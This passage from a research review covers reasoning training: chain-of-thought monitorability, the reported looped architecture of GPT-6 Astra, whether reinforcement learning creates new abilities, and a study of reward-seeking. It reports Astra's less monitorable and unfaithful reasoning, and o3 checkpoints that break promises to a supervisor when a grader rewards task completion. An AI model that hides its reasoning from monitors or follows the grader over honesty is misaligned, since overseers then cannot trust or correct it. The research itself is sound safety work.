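| One model trained for correctness and checkability together | 22.3 |

The system lost almost nothing from translation, while the joint method in the last row lost nearly 35 points. The joint method lost less in the original experiment, so this version may simply have worked less well. Kim and Lee suggest that the tax may also arise because the single prover could not reason before it began its proof. The translator, by contrast, starts from a finished solution.

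The experiment used small, old models, with Llama-2-7b-chat from 2023 as solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as verifier. Kim and Lee showed that translation preserves accuracy, and they observed that the translations generally became shorter and better structured. They ran no tests with people, so they did not show that the translations are easier for people to check.

The paper reports a "faithfulness" of 99.8%, which is the rate at which the translator's answer agreed with the solver's. This is much weaker than faithfulness in the usual sense, because the translator explains an answer the solver has already reached and can use completely different reasoning to do so. A reader can use the translation to check the answer, but not to find out how the solver reached it.

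Rewarding reasoning for looking good can hide its faults rather than remove them. OpenAI therefore tries not to reward or penalise the chain of thought, as its chief scientist explains in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). Training that rewards only the result gives the model no direct reason to conceal anything in its reasoning. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it conflicts with Yu and colleagues' proposal to reward properties of the reasoning itself. A translator avoids the conflict, because developers can reward the text that users read and leave the chain of thought alone. Pachocki concedes that it is becoming harder to leave the chain of thought unsupervised, because current models mix it with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise.

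### Astra and reasoning outside the text

All these methods assume that the model does much of its reasoning in text, which may not hold for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking.

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, one after another, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps of computation it can do before producing a token. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to rely on its chain of thought. The reported technique, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, runs some layers more than once for the same token. If a 60-layer model ran 20 of its layers three times, it would do 100 layers' worth of sequential computation and could work through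 more of a problem before writing anything.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that such reactions come from a fear that companies may gradually move reasoning into a form people can't read, because it is cheaper than writing in English. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several critics worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since competitors may adopt the technique and take it further if one leading company uses it.

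Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. At that depth, Astra would still have to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looped design to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later. On 9 September, Raschka (2026) still referred to "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

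OpenAI did confirm in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the reported tests, another model read the chain of thought and tried to detect particular behaviour, such as cheating on a programming task. This worked less well for Astra across most lengths of reasoning, though the difference narrowed when Astra reasoned at length. Astra tends to write shorter and less informative reasoning than Sol, and more often writes none or almost none.

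In some tests, even long reasoning differed from what influenced the model's answer. In one, adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifted Astra's answers. Its chain of thought was readable but unfaithful, because the reasons it gave seemed independent of that opinion. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than its predecessor's did.

Astra can also do much more than earlier models when OpenAI prevents it from writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no plans to offer this setting to users, but the result means that a model could carry out more complex misbehaviour without any sign of it in its text.

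The cause of the decline is disputed. Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed it to more intelligent models rather than "architecture changes", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. The system card makes a narrower claim, that OpenAI is "quite confident" the architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought. But the card reports that this control grew along with the ability to work without written reasoning, and greater depth is an obvious way to increase that ability. Outsiders can't settle the question without details of the design. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing it down, which companies could publish.

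The more reasoning a model does without writing it down, the less of its reasoning a reward on the text shapes. A reward for correct steps, for using a single language or for a verifier's approval makes certain tokens more likely. Training also changes the layers that carry out the hidden computation, but only towards producing the rewarded text. If a model has to write "4 × 6 = 24" to reach the answer 19, rewarding that step also improves the calculation. If it has already computed 19 before it writes anything, the same reward may improve only its explanation. A reward for the final answer still strengthens whatever computation produced it, written or not.

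## Does reinforcement learning create new abilities or strengthen existing ones?

RL can reinforce a solution only after the model has produced it, and researchers disagree about how much this limits what RL can teach. Some think the base model can already produce the solutions and RL only makes them more likely, a view often called elicitation. Others think RL can also teach the model methods that the base model had no practical chance of producing, usually by combining skills it learned separately.

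Reinforcement learning could raise a model's score on single attempts either by creating new abilities or by strengthening existing ones. To tell which happened, researchers give the base model hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem and check whether it ever produces the solutions that the trained model produces reliably. This comparison is more informative when they also know what was in the base model's pretraining data and can check every step of a solution. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so calling a solution "absent" can only mean that it is too rare to appear in a feasible number of attempts.

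### Base models catch up when given many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that reinforcement learning (RL) strengthens existing abilities. They compared base models with RL-trained versions on six mathematics benchmarks, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them over tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of problems from Google's Minerva project, for example, the share solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for the 32-billion-parameter base model than for its trained version. In another training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved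 within 256 attempts fell.

The base models might have caught up through lucky guesses, so the researchers read the solutions to problems that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The researchers found the same pattern on programming tasks, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

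They then measured how likely the base model found the trained model's solutions, using perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p over the tokens)

Here p is the probability the base model gives to each token, so low perplexity means the text is likely under that model. The trained model's solutions had perplexity as low as the base model's more typical ones, and Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had introduced no new reasoning paths. This is weaker evidence than the results from repeated attempts, because it covers only two AIME problems and a rare step can have little effect on an average. If one decisive token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of 0.001, it raises the perplexity by only 0.7%.

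Changing the RL training made little difference to the overall result. Six RL algorithms performed about equally well, and 32 attempts per problem during training worked only slightly better than eight. Making the trained model's output as random as the base model's did not close the gap between them either. But a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts both had, because DeepSeek-R1's solutions had given it methods it would rarely have found alone.

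### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward doesn't depend on whether their answers are right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that even rewards that tend to favour wrong answers can produce gains. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the improvement must come from something the model already had.

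Qwen's gains from random rewards may partly reflect test problems it had already seen in training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination because the training and test problems in MATH are so similar.

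Another explanation is GRPO's clipping rule. With random rewards, increases and decreases in a token's probability cancel out on average, but clipping limits the increase sooner for a rare token than for a common one. Training could therefore strengthen the model's existing tendencies, which for this model include writing solutions that look like program code. Other researchers calculate that this effect is too small to matter. They argue that a strong model has fewer wrong attempts for a random reward to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

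Mao and colleagues used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised questions cannot be the whole explanation. They applied RL to copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model saved at different points in its training. For copies saved early in pretraining, even correct rewards did little. For those saved later in pretraining, correct rewards worked but random ones still had little effect. For those saved after mid-training began, random rewards sometimes produced large gains too. A copy's score before RL was a poor guide to how much it could improve. Two copies that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

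In another test, the researchers took one copy of the model from the end of pretraining and another from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They trained both on the same attempts, written by the earlier copy, with the same random rewards. The later copy's score rose from 13.5% to as much as 80.0%, while the earlier copy's rose from 2.5% to 9.5% at most. But these are the best of 16 runs, and the average gains were only 4.5 points for the later copy and 0.6 for the earlier one. Random rewards change the model in random directions, and identifying the best run requires the right answers. The result shows that after brief mid-training, a small change to the model could greatly improve its performance, but random rewards seldom produce that change.

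An improvement on an old benchmark is therefore poor evidence that RL taught a model anything, especially if the model is from the Qwen2.5-Math family. A convincing test needs problems newer than the model or a comparison run with random rewards.

### Longer training

Those who think reinforcement learning creates new abilities replied that most of these experiments stopped too early. NVIDIA's ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, on puzzles as well as mathematics and code. It used a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving too far from a reference copy, to keep the model's answers varied. It also reset the reference copy periodically so that the penalty didn't limit further learning. ProRL reported that the trained model could solve some problems that its starting model failed even after many attempts.

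*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim on 3,404 questions, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of its researchers had also worked on ProRL. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance accounts for some of these changes, because a model that solves a question once in 1,024 attempts on average will still fail 1,024 times in a row in 37% of tests that long. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

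The totals don't show how much the results differ between tasks. On a graph-colouring puzzle, RL raised accuracy on single attempts from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every question within 2,048 attempts, as the elicitation view predicts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and the original model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the original model 40%.

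Wu and colleagues also report that the starting model solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 within 8,192 attempts, compared with 83.3% for the first ProRL model. These scores are almost useless as a measure of reasoning, because blind guessing would solve about 99.97% of the questions in that many attempts. A model with more varied answers is more likely to get one right by luck, and RL often makes a model's answers less varied, so the base model has an advantage in such tests.

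The ProRL starting model had also been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it had already learned from many worked solutions. RL therefore had less to add than it would in a model with little training on reasoning.

### Combining skills the model already has

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for new abilities in combinations of old ones. The model had to predict what functions do to a string of letters. For example, if g writes a string twice and f reverses it, then f(g("ab")) is "baba". A model may be able to apply each function separately but not apply one to the result of the other.

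The researchers taught the model the separate functions by fine-tuning, then trained it with RL. Their datasets on Hugging Face include 500,000 RL problems on single functions, 500,000 on pairs, and a test set with eight nested functions. After RL, the model could handle new combinations it had failed on before. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RL taught it a new skill, composition, which they compare to how people build new skills from old ones.

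Other studies have had mixed results. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models with RL on separate mathematical skills, often to more than 69% accuracy, and found that they usually failed when a problem required two of those skills together. Accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL taught a model to solve chains of three to five sub-problems, but only if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples, RL did not help, even though the model could solve each sub-problem alone. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

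Some combinations need no new method at all, only more reliable steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*, explain this with simple arithmetic. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of solving the problem is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

At that rate, the model would fail all of 128 attempts about 73% of the time and appear to lack the ability. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the chance of solving the whole problem becomes 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168, about 69 times higher. RL has strengthened an existing ability at every step, and the model can now solve a problem that seemed out of reach.

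To test this, the researchers invented systems of symbols with unfamiliar rules, trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families only on single operations, and then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the problems on which a model had failed all 128 attempts before RL, it solved 22.6% at least one time in eight afterwards, with an average success rate of about 60% on those it solved. Some skills got worse as others improved, mostly in the Llama and Gemma models, because the training maximises the average reward, which can rise even when a particular skill declines.

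These chains repeat one kind of operation, while the *OMEGA* problems require the model to recognise that two different skills fit together. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement. Making each step more reliable is enough when the model already knows how to link the steps. Otherwise, it also needs some examples of linking them.

### An experiment with known pretraining data

In most of this work, nobody knows exactly what data the base model was trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by training models with 100 million parameters from scratch on generated word problems. A program creates a network of quantities, each calculated from others, then turns it into a story about a zoo, a school or a film festival. A problem's depth is the number of arithmetic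 operations it requires, so the egg problem has a depth of two.

The researchers trained the models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every required step and the final answer were right, so a lucky guess could not raise pass@128.

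On problems with 2–10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever problems it trained on. The base model could already solve nearly all of them within 128 attempts. On problems with more operations, the result depended on the RL data. Training on problems with 11–14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15–20 operations, which the base model had almost always failed. The gains reached 42 points. Training on 7–10 operations left the model little to learn, and training on 17–20 gave it too few successes to learn from. In both cases, the reward soon stopped rising.

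Zhang and colleagues call the useful range the "edge of competence." Their result also explains why earlier studies disagreed. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while studies that found new abilities mostly used synthetic tasks that pretraining covers only lightly.

#### How much prior exposure RL needs

The researchers next tested whether RL could transfer a skill to an unfamiliar setting. The pretraining data included problems of every depth in one setting but only the simplest, with two operations, in another. These simple problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data. RL then used both settings equally, at every depth.

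RL failed in the second setting when the models had no exposure or only 0.1% exposure to it. With 1% exposure, RL worked even on problems with 20 operations and raised pass@128 by up to 60 points. The models had already learned to solve deep problems in one setting, so they needed only the basic vocabulary and relationships of the other.

The 1% figure is not a general threshold. No shares between 0.1% and 1% were tested, and because 1% of this small corpus is about 100 million tokens, it's unclear whether the share or the total amount matters. The content matters too, since in a separate test 0.1% was enough when the pretraining examples in the second setting covered every depth, even if the RL problems came only from the first setting.

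#### Mid-training and process rewards

Zhang and colleagues also compared mid-training with RL at equal compute. They estimate that one RL problem, with six attempts of up to 2,048 tokens each, uses as much compute as mid-training on 20,480 tokens. Spending 80% of the compute budget on mid-training and 20% on RL gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11–14 operations, while the reverse split gave the best pass@1 on problems with 15–20. They report that combining the two stages beat RL alone by 10.8% on these hardest problems. But with four times the budget or more, RL alone had the highest pass@128 on them, so the need for mid-training is less clear when a developer has enough compute for a lot of RL.

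For the last experiment, the reward combined the final answer with the steps:

reward = α × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × share of steps that are right

Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers improved pass@1 by 4 to 5 points on problems with 15–20 operations, and α = 0.2 gave the best results among the mixtures. The comparison gives the process reward an advantage, since the test required correct steps and the answer-only reward did not check them. The program that checked the steps was also exact, unlike learned graders, which models can exploit.

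### A task in which every step can be checked

Yuan and colleagues started from a large pretrained model, whose pretraining data may have included similar combinations. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoids this problem by using an artificial language. Each of 20 letters can expand into certain short strings, and each of those strings can contract back into its letter. If "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", then "bae" can contract to "bc" and then to "a".

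The researchers trained a small model from scratch on chains of random single moves. In the RL task, it had to reduce a long string to one particular letter within 256 tokens. At level 1, an ordinary solution fit within this limit. At each higher level, the ordinary solution needed one more move and no longer fit, so the model had to find a shorter route. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, but because the rules were known, a program could later classify every move.

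Before RL, the model solved this share of 80 test problems, 16 at each level:

| Attempts per problem | Overall (%) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.3 | 50.0 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 13.8 | 50.0 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 17.5 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 |

After RL on levels 1 to 3, the model also solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine moves, such as writing "bae" → "a" directly. Combined moves began to increase after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single moves by about iteration 12,500. Moves that contracted two separate parts of a string at once appeared even later. By the end, most of the combined moves were ones the model had already used at earlier checkpoints, so it was building up a stock of methods rather than finding a new lucky shortcut each time. An experiment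 that stopped after 5,000 iterations would have missed nearly all of these changes.

These moves emerged when the pretraining data contained long runs of contractions, but hardly at all when it contained a similar number of contractions scattered among expansions. The model needed some practice at reducing strings step by step before RL could shorten the process.

#### Why imitation copies faulty steps

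Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts, a method close to STaR, improved the model faster than GRPO at first, then stalled. The fine-tuned model also made many illegal moves. A successful attempt can contain a faulty step, and fine-tuning trains the model to imitate it too. GRPO also trains the model on failed attempts.

Suppose G attempts at a problem include n successes, and a certain move appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of all the attempts that contain the move gives

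net push = √(n(G − n)) × [k₊/n − k₋/(G − n)]

The sign depends only on whether the move is more common among successes or failures. With eight attempts and two successes, two possible moves would compare like this:

| Move | In successes | In failures | Net push under GRPO | Under imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal shortcut | 1 of 2 | 5 of 6 | −1.15 | copied |
| Legal shortcut | 2 of 2 | 1 of 6 | +2.89 | copied |

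The formula leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, so it gives only the direction of the update. Training that follows it would still reinforce a faulty step that usually earns the reward. With unlimited samples and very small updates, imitating successful attempts would change the model in the same direction as RL, which explains why imitation does well early on.

#### The test on Qwen3-4B

Abdulsalam and colleagues tested whether a larger pretrained model behaves the same way by having Qwen3-4B simplify logic circuits. They replaced the operations' names with meaningless tokens and fine-tuned the model on examples that removed one operation at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within a 128-token limit, but very few longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at the four harder levels within 16 attempts. Each of those solutions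 used at least one valid combined step.

The model correctly applied two shortcuts that the RL problems had required, on every circuit where they were relevant. It also applied a closely related third shortcut, which it had never needed in training, on 7 of 9 circuits. It never used a differently structured rule that would have helped on 11 circuits. The new method therefore carried over only to similar cases.

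Neither experiment fully rules out the possibility that RL only elicited existing abilities. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data probably included a lot of ordinary logic, which the model could have applied once it learned what the new tokens meant. In both tasks, the hard problems were hard partly because of a length limit. With more room, the starting models might have solved some of them one move at a time. RL clearly added a shorter method, which is useful but different from the ability to answer questions the models couldn't previously answer at any length.

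### When each view holds

A test with a fixed number of attempts can't prove that an ability is absent. If a model fails n times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 2.3% after 128 failures and 0.3% after 1,024. A large RL run makes millions of attempts, so it can find and reinforce a solution that such a test would miss. Abdulsalam and colleagues have stronger evidence than most, because the base model failed about 33,000 times across the 32 hardest problems, but it might still solve them on very rare occasions. Likewise, a trained model that no longer solves a problem within 256 attempts may still solve it occasionally.

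The view that RL elicits existing abilities fits the evidence best when pretraining has covered the task well. The base model can then solve most problems within a few hundred attempts, and RL mainly makes it more reliable, though the trained model sometimes no longer finds solutions that the base model found. Most published RL experiments on standard mathematics and code fit this description, particularly those with Qwen models.

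RL can do more than strengthen existing abilities when the model knows the component skills, has rarely combined them, and trains long enough on problems that it sometimes solves. Each new method then makes slightly harder problems solvable. At the trillion-parameter scale, Ring-Zero showed signs of both effects in a single run. Pass@1024 rose early, which suggests new abilities, and later only pass@1 rose, which suggests that existing ones were strengthened. If the component skills are missing, RL on final answers has nothing to reinforce, as in the settings that Zhang and colleagues' models had hardly seen.

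The clearest evidence that RL teaches models new methods comes from small models and artificial tasks, where researchers can list every skill and count every example. Pretraining data for leading commercial models covers far more, and outsiders can't tell which combinations of skills it already contains. RL may help these models less on familiar tasks, or it may help them more because they have many more component skills to combine. The small experiments can't show which effect is larger.

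### Choosing problems of the right difficulty

Both views lead to the same practical advice. Zhang and colleagues recommend problems that the model usually fails on one attempt but solves at least once in many, and they recommend choosing again as the model improves. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that are all right or all wrong, so a problem's success rate determines how many groups are useful:

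| Chance of success on each attempt | Solved within 128 attempts (%) | Groups of 16 that teach something (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 72 | 15 |
| 10% | over 99.9 | 81 |
| 50% | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |
| 99% | over 99.9 | 15 |

Problems that the model solves 1% of the time are the most likely to extend what it can do, but most groups of attempts at them contain no successes and so provide no training signal. A training set therefore also needs easier problems or some other source of successes.

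Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher model as that source. They sorted problems into five bands by how many attempts the model needed for its first success (1, 2–8, 9–32, 33–256 and more than 256). In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on teacher solutions to just 20 problems from the two hardest bands, ran GRPO on a suitable range of bands, and sorted the problems again. If most problems were in the hardest band, they kept easier ones in the training set so that enough groups of attempts included a success.

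The method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three benchmarks, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that their base models had failed, and failed 38 that the base models had solved. Because the method includes teacher solutions, these results don't show what RL can do alone.

The starting scores also look too low. One of the five, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt, although DeepSeek's older 7-billion-parameter distilled model scored over 50%. The length limit probably cut off many answers, or the checker rejected their format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish within the limit or use the expected format.

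Sorting problems this way takes a lot of computation. Cai and colleagues allowed up to 768 attempts per problem, in three sets of 256, before each round of training. A GRPO group of 16 attempts is about a fiftieth of that. DAPO achieves part of the same effect by discarding groups in which the attempts are all right or all wrong. It uses attempts that training has to make anyway, but it can't make an unsolved problem solvable.

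## What else changes when a model is trained to reason?

A model uses the same parameters for a competition maths problem, a medical question and an ordinary conversation. Training that adjusts them to improve mathematics can therefore change the model's answers to any other kind of question. The model may get better or worse at tasks it never practised. Its behaviour may also change, including whether it keeps a promise when breaking it would earn a higher reward.

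### Does practice in mathematics help with other tasks?

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that training on mathematics could improve a model in other domains. In controlled experiments, the benefits of RL carried over more widely than those of supervised fine-tuning, and RL did less damage to the model's existing abilities.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports less consistent results from training two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems from that earlier project. Each model went through 200 steps of GRPO, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem. The researchers also trained another copy of Qwen on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. For comparison, they fine-tuned both models on 40,000 mathematics solutions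 written by the larger Qwen3-32B.

RL made both models better at mathematics. On many other tasks, their scores moved in opposite directions, even though they were trained on the same problems. Adding the programming problems made Qwen better at programming but did not help on every task. Fine-tuning lowered scores on more tasks than RL did. Gemma got worse at everything outside mathematics, while Qwen improved on some tests of knowledge and planning but got worse on most of the rest. However, the fine-tuned Qwen beat the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test.

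Other differences between the models and training runs may explain part of both results. The Qwen model was a base model, whereas Gemma had already learned to follow instructions, which may account for some of the opposite shifts. The fine-tuning runs also used a learning rate 50 times higher than the RL runs did. The learning rate scales the size of each update, and larger updates can cause more forgetting whatever the training objective.

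### Why the same training helps one task and harms another

Cheng and colleagues explain their results by splitting an answer into two stages. The model picks a strategy, such as deriving a formula or trying every case, and then carries it out. RL makes a strategy more common if it tends to earn rewards on the training problems. The change then spreads to other problems that the model represents in a similar way. For a single training problem, their result for the chance of picking a given strategy on a new problem is

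new chance ∝ old chance × (chance on the training problem after RL / chance before RL)^c

where c measures how much the model's representations of the two problems overlap. If c is zero, nothing carries over.

Suppose that RL doubles the chance of deriving a formula on the training problem, from 30% to 60%, and that the chance of trying every case falls from 70% to 40%. On a new problem, the model used to pick each strategy half the time. After training, the chances are:

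| Strategy on the new problem | Before RL | After RL, c = 0.5 | After RL, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derive a formula | 50% | 65% | 78% |
| Try every case | 50% | 35% | 22% |

If a formula solves the new problem, the model has improved at a task it never practised. But if the problem can only be solved by trying every case, the model now takes the right approach 22% of the time instead of 50%. It may work through cases as well as before, but it does so less often. A high overlap between two tasks therefore makes a large effect likely, but that effect may be good or bad.

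The same reasoning may also explain why fine-tuning causes more forgetting. If three strategies solve a training problem, RL can reinforce all three and roughly preserve how often the model uses each one. Fine-tuning reinforces only the strategy in the example solution, so the outcome depends heavily on where the examples come from. Qwen3-32B's solutions are probably closer to the smaller Qwen model's own than to Gemma's, which is consistent with Gemma's wider losses. Cheng and colleagues also cite research that found a major reason RL causes less forgetting is that it trains a model on its own attempts.

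### Fewer strategies, and some unfamiliar ones

To test whether RL changes the choice of strategy, the researchers collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before RL and another 16 after it. A language model described the strategy in each answer and grouped answers that used the same one, ignoring differences in notation or arithmetic. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with the largest drops on programming questions. One of these asked for the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a certain distance apart in a list. The base model used three strategies, including a binary search that all 16 answers used after RL.

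Yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one question, the base model always compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used a faster search.

Sixteen answers are too few to show that these strategies are new. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in any of the 16. A second batch of 16 answers from the base model would also contain some strategies missing from the first. The 12.7% is therefore an upper limit on what RL might have added for these questions, and the true share could be far smaller.

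A model that loses variety doesn't always solve fewer problems when it has many attempts. On BoxNet, a puzzle from the ReasoningGym collection, RL on mathematics raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's pass@1024 on the same puzzle rose even though its pass@1 fell. On AIME 2024, Qwen's pass@1 rose and its pass@1024 fell, although lucky guesses make pass@1024 a poor measure on that exam. On a set of competition programming problems, whether Qwen's pass@1024 rose or fell depended on whether it was trained on mathematics alone or on mathematics and code.

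When a model gets many attempts at each problem, its score depends mostly on the problems it almost never solves, so RL can raise the score just by getting the model to use a rare strategy more often. Cheng and colleagues' mathematical analysis assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it shows that pass@1024 can rise without any new ones, but it can't show whether RL ever creates them.

Using fewer strategies on each question may also mean that the model is choosing better. *Select and Improve* found that a model trained with RL can learn to match different strategies from its pretraining data to different problems, rather than using one strategy for everything. A model needs varied pretraining data to do this.

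### Following the grader instead of the user

A reward reinforces whatever led to it, including habits the developers did not intend, such as Ring-Zero's guessing when it was about to reach its length limit. Another such habit is working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell this habit from an honest attempt at the task, because both lead to the same answers.

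Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what a model had learned about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed as well:

1. A language model writes several thousand documents, such as memos, news articles and company style guides. They describe a world in which the grader prefers one style of program code and users prefer the opposite style. Another set describes the reverse.
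2. The researchers train one copy of the model under study on each set, with ordinary next-token prediction. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, never how AI models behave, so there is no behaviour to imitate.
3. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and a program counts how often each style appears.

If the style follows the grader's preference in both copies, the model prioritises the grader's preference over the user's. The researchers used documents because they expected that a strong model reading such preferences in a prompt would disbelieve them or recognise a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer.

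The documents have to give two parties opposing preferences. In earlier trials, they described only one party's preferences, and the model assumed the others shared them. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, and concluded that the leadership must want it too. With opposing preferences, the method correctly identified whether each of three specially trained models had learned to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership.

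The researchers measured the size of the effect in log-odds, where the log-odds of a rate p are ln[p/(1 − p)]. This scale keeps rates close to 0% or 100% comparable with those in the middle:

gap = log-odds of a behaviour when the grader prefers it − log-odds when the grader prefers the opposite

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of an RL run that aimed only at capability, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew as RL went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership, the gap stayed flat or changed much less. RL had specifically strengthened the grader's influence, though the trend was clearer on some sets than on others.

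A further test involved honesty instead of style. The model had promised its supervisor something, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of attempts in which it did so:

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

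Reading documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task made little difference to how often the late version broke the promise. Only documents with the opposite claim changed its behaviour, so by then its honesty depended largely on what it had learned about the reward. It often stated the choice openly in its chain of thought.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The researchers tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests of its code. The grader's preferences shifted this version's behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

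These were intermediate versions of o3, so the results don't describe the model OpenAI released. The effect may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on the published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's RL was modest in scale and followed preference tuning. Either difference might explain the result, as might the limits of a small replication.

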